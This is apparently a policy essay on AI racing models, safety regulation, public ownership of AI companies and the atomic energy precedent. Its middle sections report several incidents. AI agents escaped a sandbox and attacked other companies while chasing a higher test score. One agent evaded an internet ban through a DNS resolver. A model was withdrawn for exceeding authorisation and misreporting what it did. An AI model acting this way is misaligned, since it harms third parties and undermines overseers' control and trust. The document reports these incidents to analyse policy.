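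Fudenberg and Koh's model also limits the claim that competition drives developers to cut safety. In the model, firms keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low, but they don't race when it is high, because each is too afraid of a disaster that would harm it as well. Developers who believed the danger was great enough would slow down for their own sake, but they may not believe it until after an accident.

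### Adding a safety rule

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a government in their model, so this example extends it. If the lead stays at 0.2 and the enmity at 0.8, but a law sets a minimum safety level of 0.5 for both teams, the second team can no longer overtake by dropping below 0.5. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 without being overtaken, so it does, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 30%.

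The leader ends up well above the legal minimum because the law stops its rival from catching up by being reckless. A minimum can therefore make the leader safer even if the leader already exceeds it. For example, a minimum of 0.1 would raise the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.3.

If the minimum of 0.5 binds only the leader, the rival can win with a safety level of about 0.3. Its expected payoff is about 0.3 from overtaking and only 0.1 from standing aside (0.5 × 0.2), so it overtakes. The chance of disaster is about 70%, slightly lower than with no rule, but the rule lets the team it does not cover win the race. A weaker one-sided rule makes disaster more likely. If the leader alone must meet a minimum of 0.3, the rival wins with a safety level of about 0.1.

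| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Leader | 0.25 | 75% |
| Minimum of 0.1 for both | Leader | 0.30 | 70% |
| Minimum of 0.5 for both | Leader | 0.70 | 30% |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the leader only | Rival | about 0.30 | about 70% |
| Minimum of 0.3 for the leader only | Rival | about 0.10 | about 90% |

### What the model leaves out

These numbers illustrate the argument but are not estimates of any real danger. Nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic. The model also assumes that one team wins everything and that a careless team suffers no consequences until the final disaster.

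Real developers can suffer the consequences of poor safety much sooner. A company whose model leaks private files may face lawsuits and lose its reputation, along with customers who would have paid extra for a safer product. These pressures should make developers invest more in safety than the formula predicts, and they are the main reason to doubt that competition always favours careless developers.

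Government rules work best when the developer bears the consequences of its own mistakes. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which unsafe developers move faster and save money, but the risk falls only on the developer that takes it. This describes a chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice fairly well. Armstrong and colleagues' model fits loss of control better, because a disaster would harm everyone and might leave nobody able to sue.

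Racing can be dangerous even when no developer cuts safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple picture from Carlsmith, in which AI is safe only while its capabilities stay within the range its developer knows how to handle. Safety research widens that range, but racing gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next arrives.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such races. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and people also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. The study attributes the unsafe choices to competition and not just to a taste for risk. Its participants had no safety staff, lawyers or shareholders, so the result is weak evidence about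 companies, but it is consistent with the model, in which the pressure comes from the team trying to catch up.

### OpenAI's two pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is the best available test of whether a developer can stop alone. In July, thousands of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be closed off from the internet. Hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Axios reports that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, and that they were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

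OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It described the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its training and testing, and estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

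Anthropic carried on. A few days earlier, it had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI stopped some of its work while its closest rival kept going and investors were watching, which the argument from racing predicts a company will not do.

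On 20 September, despite the August safeguards, an OpenAI agent got around a ban on using the internet during an information-search test. It found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that looks up website addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether while it closed the gap. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, this second pause ended on 1 October, and frontier training then continued without live internet access.

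In late September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) notes that OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so it gave up a major product launch.

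The cancelled release is better evidence of self-restraint than the pauses. OpenAI paused in July only after its agents had broken into other companies, but it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it. Commercial motives probably explain part of that decision, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product. This supports the view that customers can make safety profitable. But customers notice only some dangers, and they would have had much less reason to care about an agent that escaped during training.

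OpenAI kept its place, and in early December its GPT-6.2 Astra came first in the tests by Kan and colleagues. A leading developer can evidently pause alone twice in three months, for up to two weeks each time, and stay at the front. But since 2023 the top developer's lead has usually lasted up to about three months, so a developer that paused for six months might lose its place.

The incidents also show that a developer can pause in good faith and still do too little. Between the two pauses, OpenAI admitted dozens of further incidents from before 20 July. Some involved government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some cases its agents had put ChatGPT users' private images on the internet. The September escape happened about a month after OpenAI announced its improved controls. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government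 sites* that the company expects to have to pause again.

OpenAI may have paused despite the pressure to race partly to keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. Skilled researchers are scarce and can move to a rival, so a developer that frightens them also loses speed. The model of Armstrong and colleagues does not include this effect.

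OpenAI was also following rules that it had written and could change. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger needs safeguards during development as well as after release. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but the company's leaders, overseen by a committee of the board, can reject its advice. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, as one of its models approached the Critical level for the first time. The changes may well have improved the framework, but a developer under pressure could loosen such a document just as easily.

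In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a firmer measure, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman also discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival developers, though getting them to agree might be difficult. The record of 2026 therefore contradicts the claim that no developer can stop alone, but not the weaker claim that none will stop alone for as long as the danger may require.

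### Whom a state can bind

The US government can bind the three leading developers because they are all American, but it cannot bind Moonshot or any other Chinese developer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concluded in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

His argument is about a rule that binds only some racers, and it can be tested in the model. Suppose the earlier example also includes a foreign team that is 0.5 behind the leader, has the same enmity of 0.8, and is beyond the law's reach, and that the law sets a minimum of 0.5 for the two domestic teams. The leader could go up to 0.7 without being overtaken by the domestic rival, as before, but the foreign team would overtake if the leader went above 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The leader therefore settles at 0.625, which is far better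 than the 0.25 it would choose with no rule.

With a stricter minimum of 0.7, the foreign team would win with a safety level of about 0.2, and the danger would be higher than with no law. Bessent's objection is therefore a good objection to a rule so strict that it eliminates the lead over foreign developers, but it does not defeat a milder rule, whose main effect is to stop the leading American companies from racing one another.

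The size of that lead determines how strict a national rule can safely be. Epoch AI estimates an average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models. If that estimate also holds for unreleased models, it leaves time for a good deal of safety work. Theft of the weights would destroy the lead at once, so a country that wants strict safety rules also has a strong reason to make its developers guard their models. Greater hostility between states would also limit how strict the rules could safely be. With an enmity of 1 for the foreign team, the leader in the example could go only to 0.5.

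An agreement between governments could extend the rule to everyone. Condon reports that in September President Trump and President Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers and to coordinate on safety. Sharing information does not bind any developer, and Trump said soon afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Whether officials would do it well

The examples with a legal minimum assume that officials can measure safety. If they measure the wrong thing, developers will lose time without becoming safer, so the quality of the government's testers matters a great deal.

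The American testing office is weak. The administration renamed it from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. The office is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, but the White House had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A testing office that answers to politicians may find it hard to fail a model the president likes or to pass one from a company he dislikes.

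In June a House committee advanced a bill from Representative Obernolte that would establish the office in law and authorise money for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Meanwhile, outside firms have supplied some of the expertise. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry and the first from its partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent body, had announced its own evaluation platform in July. The platform grades models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026), which should make it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

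The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that no outside expert can catch a mistake in the classified hacking tests under Order 14409, because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers. Their review would take extra time, and government agencies would still make the final decision.

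Britain has invested more in testing. It gave an initial £100 million to a taskforce that became its institute in 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. By the end of 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 models, and had found ways past every set of safeguards it tried to break. In 2026 it found 19 instances of attempted attacks by Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. This record shows that a government can hire people who find real problems. But the institute has relied on developers to give it access voluntarily, so its record does not show what would happen if such people had to decide whether a model may go on sale, while facing a deadline and a company's lawyers.

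The American office has found problems too. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the office's small team of testers had discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that the company had missed. Together, the flaws could let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Officials also don't need to understand AI better than its developers to write a useful rule. OpenAI's agents escaped through weaknesses in the isolation of its test systems, and Axios reports that Anthropic accidentally gave some of its models internet access during tests. Requiring developers to keep dangerous tests off the internet and let an outsider check the isolation calls for ordinary security skills. Requiring them to prove that a model has no harmful aims would be much harder to enforce, because nobody yet knows how to prove it.

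Sceptics reply that even sensible rules change once they exist. Kristian Stout, in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), thinks that classified tests and final federal decisions could "grow teeth later", with officials using them to press developers over lawful content or to delay tools that defenders need. He also doubts that each new model adds enough danger to justify its own review, because he thinks models improve gradually at finding software flaws. He wrote in June, and later events weaken that last point. By September OpenAI had judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

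Stout's historical examples are harder to dismiss. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys officials would hold, and a researcher soon found a serious flaw in it. Export rules from the same period required companies to weaken the encryption they sold abroad. Some web software still supported that weak encryption years later, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit it. Both measures were security policies, but the export rules made ordinary users less secure, and the Clipper Chip would have done the same.

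Stout also expects a slow review process to favour incumbents, because only the richest companies could afford it. In the racing model, this would make development safer. If compliance sets the second team back more than the leader, so that the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3, the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.375. The harm from entrenching an incumbent would instead be higher prices, fewer new ideas and more power for one company.

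Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as the FRONTIER Act would do for its heaviest duties. That works if the exempt companies are far behind. If one of them is close to the front, the law restrains the leader but not its rival, and this is the situation in which the reckless team wins. A threshold based on computing power could miss such a competitor, as the case of Kimi K2.5 suggests.

It is unclear whether incumbents want regulation because it would protect them. In the five weeks before mid-July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a call for rules on frontier AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Yet Axios also reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in several states. A company that expected such audits to shut out its rivals would have had little reason to fight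 them, though it might still welcome federal rules that it had helped to write. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, OpenAI asked governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release, and to change developers' incentives so that safety keeps pace with capability. Lawmakers can judge that request by whether OpenAI supports a bill that would let those bodies delay one of its own models.

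## Public ownership of AI companies

Public ownership would give the state what economists call residual control, the right to decide whatever contracts and laws leave open. Rules can require only what their drafters thought of and what inspectors can check. If engineers notice a model behaving oddly in a way that no law mentions, a regulator may have no power to act, but an owner can tell them to stop and investigate. How much public ownership would add to regulation therefore depends on how much of AI safety cannot be written into enforceable rules.

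### When a public owner does better

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself rather than pay a private company to run it. Their main example was prisons. They regard regulation as another contract with gaps, so their model also bears on the choice between owning AI developers and regulating them.

The person who runs the service can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by *b*(*e*), in ways too vague for any contract to forbid. The other kind of effort adds improvements worth *β*(*i*). Compared with the basic service in the contract, society gains

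*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*.

A private owner can cut costs without permission. He keeps the whole saving and ignores the lost quality, so he cuts until one more unit of effort saves only one unit of money. To be paid for an improvement, he has to bargain with the government, and the model assumes they split the gain equally. He therefore puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality.

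A public manager needs the state's approval for both kinds of change. She cannot profit from a saving that ruins quality, because the state would consider the damage before agreeing. But the state could also replace her and still get some of the gains from her ideas. The share it would lose is *λ*, and after bargaining she keeps half of it, *λ*/2. She cuts costs less recklessly than the private owner but puts less effort into both kinds of change.

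Suppose, for example, that savings are 4√*e*, improvements are worth 4√*i*, *λ* is 0.5, and each unit saved destroys 0.8 units of quality that no contract can protect.

- The private owner chooses *e* = 4 and saves 8, of which society keeps only 1.6 after the loss of quality. He chooses *i* = 1, which adds 4. The net value is 1.6 + 4 − 4 − 1 = 0.6.
- The public manager keeps a quarter of any net gain, so she hardly bothers with savings. She chooses *e* = 0.01, which is worth 0.08 to society, and *i* = 0.25, which adds 2. The net value is 0.08 + 2 − 0.01 − 0.25 = 1.82.

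If each unit saved destroys only 0.2 units of quality, private ownership does better, with 5.4 against 2.9 for public ownership. The two are equal when the loss is about 0.63 units. The table also shows two variations on the first case and the value that someone who cared about everything would achieve.

| Case | Private | Public | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit saved costs 0.8 of quality | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
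| Each unit saved costs 0.2 of quality | 5.4 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Costs 0.8, and improvements are worth twice as much | 9.6 | 7.1 | 16.2 |
| Costs 0.8, and the state cannot replace the manager (*λ* = 1) | 0.6 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Hart and colleagues prove general conditions under which each form of ownership is better. Private ownership is better when cost-cutting hardly harms quality, or when there is little to cut and public managers have weak incentives. Public ownership is better when the harm to quality cancels nearly all the savings, as long as either improvements matter little or the manager is almost irreplaceable.

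### Applying the model to AI

Some safety work, such as keeping dangerous tests off the internet, is easy to put into a rule. It is much harder to check whether staff searched hard for a fault that might have delayed a release, or whether the people monitoring AI agents understood what they saw. A law could make every developer use as much computing power on monitoring as OpenAI does, but a developer could meet that requirement with monitoring that catches very little.

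As testers improve, regulators can measure more dangers and write rules about them. This reduces the quality lost for each unit of cost saved, which strengthens the case for private ownership. The case for public ownership is strongest when nobody knows how to measure safety, although a minister in charge of an AI developer wouldn't know how to measure it either and could only insist on caution.

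The third case in the table is the main economic argument for leaving the companies private. At 0.8, doubling the value of improvements is enough to put private ownership ahead, and many people expect AI to bring enormous improvements in medicine and science. But the economic model counts every improvement as good for society. A more capable AI may also be better at hacking, so part of what a private developer adds to *β* could harm everyone else.

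The model also leaves out competition for customers. Hart and colleagues point out that if buyers can judge quality and many suppliers compete, a private owner has exactly the right incentives, because customers pay less for a worse product. This argument applies fairly well to a chatbot's accuracy, but not to the risk that someone steals the weights, since most of the resulting harm would fall on people who aren't customers.

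Another assumption that favours private ownership is that cost cuts never destroy more than they save, although the authors accept that such cuts can happen. A developer that skips a test to save a few million dollars might cause billions in damage. The government would then want to pay the owner not to make the cut, and an unscrupulous owner could profit from thinking up dangerous cuts.

Two of the paper's examples support opposite conclusions about who should own AI companies. In the first, weapons design should be private because an army can specify and test a weapon's performance and new ideas matter a great deal. In the second, the armed forces should be public because a private owner of nuclear weapons could refuse to use them in an emergency unless the government paid more, or could threaten the country with them. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it would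 have to wait for a private company to break its contract, which might be too late. An AI developer resembles the weapons designer as long as customers and officials can test what it makes, but it would resemble the private army if its models could do vast damage before anyone proved a breach of contract.

All these results assume that state officials want what is best for the rest of society. The paper then drops this assumption. A corrupt politician will privatise too much, because a buyer will pay a larger bribe for a company than a manager will for an insecure job. A politician who wants to reward supporters with public jobs will privatise too little. Neither case describes a government that wants AI in order to watch its own citizens, which many opponents of nationalisation fear most.

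### Taking over failed companies or successful ones

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the US government should take over both companies if investors conclude that neither can make a lasting profit. Schneier and Sanders already doubt that either can, because frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and competitors only a few months behind give similar models away.

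The proposal would split each company in two. Its researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. Its computers would become a utility, like a water supply, with local or regional owners and strict price regulation. The public would get models without advertising, trained only on properly licensed data. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers' pay would be brought in line with civil servants' pay.

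Waiting for a collapse would make the purchase much cheaper, but keeping the staff would be difficult. Google and Meta fund AI partly from their other businesses and might well survive a crash that ruined OpenAI and Anthropic. They could then hire any researchers who were unhappy with a civil servant's salary. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave. They also say that a frontier model is worth little after a few months, so a government that lost the researchers would soon own little of value except the computers.

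The plan would also not cover developers that stayed profitable. It might still slow the race, because the new public laboratories would aim for useful products and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across almost all mental work).

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take over AI companies now, without compensating their owners. He was replying to readers who had taken an earlier column of his as a call to bail the companies out, one of whom had told him how much France paid industry for its nationalisations in the 1980s. He opposes compensation because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction and taking it from the owners as a question of sovereignty. He suggests using the Defense Production Act.

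He also attacks the kind of rule that public ownership would replace. Under a draft bill that Anthropic supports, he writes, officials could block a model that risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to cause any smaller harm. That reading of the law is unfair, since a company whose product killed 40 people would still face lawsuits and perhaps prosecution. But officials might be unable to act in advance against a danger just below the threshold, whereas a public owner could.

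American law makes it very difficult for the government to confiscate a company. The Defense Production Act lets a president put government orders ahead of other customers' and direct scarce materials, but it does not let him take a company without paying for it. When President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so. Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment would still entitle the owners to just compensation. Investors are talking of trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic, so the compensation would be huge unless the companies had already collapsed.

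### The case against a state owner

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes all state ownership, including small shareholdings. He sees markets as a way to find out which ideas work. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago, so a government choosing which companies to own at that time would probably have missed them.

He also expects politics to replace competition. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to see the interests of the existing companies as the public interest. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the board that set American airlines' routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the board could not be reformed and helped to abolish it. This is good evidence about officials who control prices and decide who may compete. But the airlines were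 private, so it counts against heavy licensing at least as much as against public ownership.

Thierer's best example of political control is U.S. Steel. The Trump administration obtained a single special share in the company when Japan's Nippon Steel bought it, then used the share to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. Thierer fears that officials with the same power over an AI company would use it to shape what its models tell people. That would affect far more people than a decision about one town's steel plant, because a chatbot answers questions from millions of voters.

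An op-ed in The Hill offers an older example. In 1903 the US government spent the modern equivalent of $1.6 million on Samuel Langley's flying machines, which fell into the Potomac. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew, after spending the equivalent of about $70,000. The government had not taken over the Wrights' workshop or banned private aircraft. The story is therefore a warning against putting all of a country's research under one owner, which a public laboratory that competes with private ones would not do.

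The economist Tyler Cowen, who is more concerned about foreign competition, argued in a March 2026 column for The Free Press that either nationalising AI development or slowing it down would make the United States lose the arms race. According to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), he based this argument on what organisations can do, not on ideology.

In the ownership model's worked example, the public manager produced half as much improvement as the private owner. If nationalised American developers also advanced half as fast, while Chinese developers kept their pace, the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimates would disappear after 14 months. This is only a rough illustration, because the example's numbers are made up and nobody has measured how much a takeover would slow a frontier developer. Cowen's argument is strongest against a plan to nationalise all the leading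 companies, and weaker against Schneier and Sanders's proposal to take over only companies that investors had already abandoned.

Cowen's other argument would apply even if public laboratories were as inventive as private ones. In the closing lines of the column, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and he cites the Vietnam War. This objection also applies to a government that buys the best models from private companies. Cowen seems to recognise this, since he calls for prudent military purchasing and some anti-war scepticism.

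### A share of the profits, or a say in decisions

Most proposals politicians discussed in 2026 were for partial ownership. A shareholding can bring in money, voting rights, or both. Money is enough if the aim is for the public to share in AI's profits, but using a shareholding to prevent a disaster requires voting rights.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who is on the left of American politics, wants both. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. The tax would cover data centres and advanced robotics as well as AI models. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work within 90 days.

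A seven-member commission would hold the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, says the commission would vote to block decisions that harm the public. Half the votes are enough to block a resolution, and usually enough to pass one if the other shares are spread among many holders.

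The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, which the senator expects to provide more than $1,000 for every American. If the fund is worth $7 trillion, as he estimates, 5% is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 each for about 340 million people. The payments would therefore leave very little at first for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

Critics told The Center Square, a news service, that the tax would drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters offshore if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same. But someone could still found the next company in another country. Investors in an American start-up would know that half of it would go to the fund as soon as its AI sales reached $200 million, so some would invest less or go elsewhere.

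OpenAI reportedly proposed a stake a tenth of that size. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had suggested each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to American public funds. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks with the White House.

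President Trump has been interested in the government taking stakes in AI companies, but not in taking them over. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 5 June he spoke of giving Americans "a partnership in this revolution". *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) describes his idea as voluntary stakes that would give the government a direct cut. In an interview published on 1 October, he ruled out nationalising the frontier developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

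His model is the chipmaker Intel, in which the government took a stake of about 10% in August 2025. By May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion (Malay Mail, 2026). But the deal gave officials no say in how Intel runs its business, and the government had more influence over the company before it became the largest shareholder. Tierney (2025), in *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, notes that the government promised to vote as Intel's managers direct and that it turned conditional grants into unconditional capital.

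| Arrangement | State's share | Money for the public | Control for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders's bill | 50% | 5% of the fund's value each year | Enough votes to block decisions |
| Altman's idea | 5% | Any dividends and growth in value | Very little |
| Trump's remarks on AI companies | Not stated | "Direct cut" | Not stated |
| Intel, 2025 | About 10% | A large gain on paper | None |
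| U.S. Steel | One special share | Little or none | Power to keep a plant open |

A state that wants only money can raise it through tax instead of owning shares. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, points out that corporation tax already gives the government a share of every company's profits and losses, because companies can use past losses to reduce later tax. The federal rate is 21%, so a profitable developer would pay far more in tax than a 5% stake would earn in dividends. Shares work better when a company's value rises long before it makes a profit, as has happened with AI developers.

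### When the regulator is also a shareholder

Suppose the government owns part of a developer worth $1 trillion, and government testers want to delay a new model. If the delay would lower the share price by 10%, the government would lose $5 billion with a 5% stake and $50 billion with a 50% stake. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would reduce the value of a company the government has backed. It adds that agencies may prefer to buy that company's products.

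Governments have owned banks and carmakers without much trouble. In *The Shareholder's Brake*, newsletter writer scenarica explains why AI may be different. A bank's regulator and its shareholders have mostly the same interests, because both want the bank to stay solvent. An AI regulator, however, may need to stop a product just when it is most valuable. The US government also made most of the bank stakes it took after the 2008 crash temporary and non-voting, because officials already saw the conflict between owning a company and regulating it.

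The size of the conflict depends on politics as well as money. The government already collects 21% of profits in tax, so a 5% stake would add only modestly to what it loses when a company does badly. But the share price is public every day, and politicians can take credit when it rises. President Trump asked of the Intel stake, "Do I get credit for it?" A president who had boasted about a stake in OpenAI would find it embarrassing to let his officials halt its best model.

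A developer might offer shares for this reason. Kalash observes that a small equity stake may cost a company less than strict regulation or a competition case. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this was Altman's motive. The danger exists whatever he intended, because officials could become more lenient without anyone asking them to.

One remedy is to give the shares to a commission with no regulatory role, as Senator Sanders's bill does. But the bill tells the commission to promote both public safety and financial solvency, so the commission would face the same conflict. *The Shareholder President*, an article on the University of Illinois Law Review's website, also doubts that any such body could stay independent. The Supreme Court has embraced the theory that the president controls the whole executive branch, which would let the president direct both the officials who vote the shares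 and those who enforce the rules. Compliance with a law barring the government from voting its shares would be easier to check, but such a law would also stop the government from using them to block dangerous decisions.

Holding the same percentage of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business would remove one source of bias, because a government would gain little when one company overtook another. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can take more precautions if it minds less about a rival winning. The bill's 50% stakes might have some of that effect, because a commission with votes in all the companies could tell them to stop undercutting each other's safety work. Passive stakes of 5% would hardly change how much each company's managers want to win.

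Government stakes also outlast the politicians who acquire them. Axios reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, opposed such stakes partly because of what Democrats might later do with them. Democrats have the same reason to be wary of Senator Sanders's bill, since any Republican president would nominate the commissioners.

### The atomic energy precedent

The United States has put a dangerous new technology under public ownership before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb project at the start of 1947. The commission owned all the fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it. The law also prohibited private patents on atomic weapons and kept most knowledge about their design and production secret.

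Private organisations still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, both under contract. The state owned the plants and materials and decided what to make, while the contractors supplied managers and scientists. A government that took over an AI developer could make a similar arrangement and avoid putting every researcher on a civil-service salary.

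The record of the US Atomic Energy Commission is mixed, although OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, calls the commission a cautionary tale against nationalisation. American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the navy launched a nuclear-powered submarine in 1954, so public ownership did not prevent rapid invention. In both cases the state was the only customer and could tell whether the product worked.

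Civilian nuclear power came more slowly. Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954, partly to bring in private money and ideas, and let companies build and own reactors under licence. The first full-scale American power station opened in 1957, a year after Britain's, which was also public, so state ownership alone cannot explain the delay. The commission had put weapons first, and its secrecy had kept most American companies from learning enough to compete.

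Public ownership did not protect the Manhattan Project's secrets. Spies inside the project helped the Soviet Union develop its first bomb, which it tested in 1949. A publicly owned AI developer would be just as attractive to spies, and copied model weights would be far more useful to them than drawings of a bomb, because the thief could run the model without first building anything like a plutonium plant.

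After 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics complained for years that it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate agency. The commission didn't own shares in the power companies, so the same conflict can arise even without public ownership, wherever officials are responsible for an industry's success.

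The comparison with AI fails in several ways. In 1946 the government already owned the bomb project and had nobody to buy out, whereas AI developers have private shareholders and vast numbers of customers. Inspectors can count and guard uranium and plutonium, but model weights are easy to copy, and some developers publish theirs. So a government could own every frontier developer in the country and still have no monopoly on powerful AI.

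Advanced chips are closer to uranium, because few factories can make them and a large data centre is hard to hide. The 1954 law licensed private reactors but kept the fuel in public ownership for another ten years. Under a similar law for AI, the state would own the largest computing centres and rent them to licensed private developers. Officials could then stop a dangerous training run without being responsible for inventing the next model. This would work only as long as training a frontier model required more chips than someone could gather unnoticed.

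## One project or several

Whether the state or private investors own a country's frontier AI, there can be one project or several.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) is the most detailed study of whether to merge Western projects into one. It examines how a merger would affect racing between Western firms, racing with China, security against theft, and the concentration of power. It counts the result as a single project only if one organisation does all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Under this definition, there would still be several projects if a licensing office approved every training run.

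### Racing at home and with China

A merger would stop Western firms racing each other, but Hadshar and Davidson expect this to help less than it might seem, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulators could restrain several firms without merging them. Competition also sometimes improves safety. Firms look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

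The events of 2026 give this last hope mixed support. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's pause in August, but both companies signed the unenforceable Joint Commitment in September.

In the racing example with a foreign team 0.5 behind, regulation does as well as a merger. A minimum safety level of 0.5 for both domestic teams lets the leader raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.625. Merging the two teams would also give 0.625, because only the foreign team could then overtake. A merger would therefore be safer than regulation only if officials could not write or enforce the minimum.

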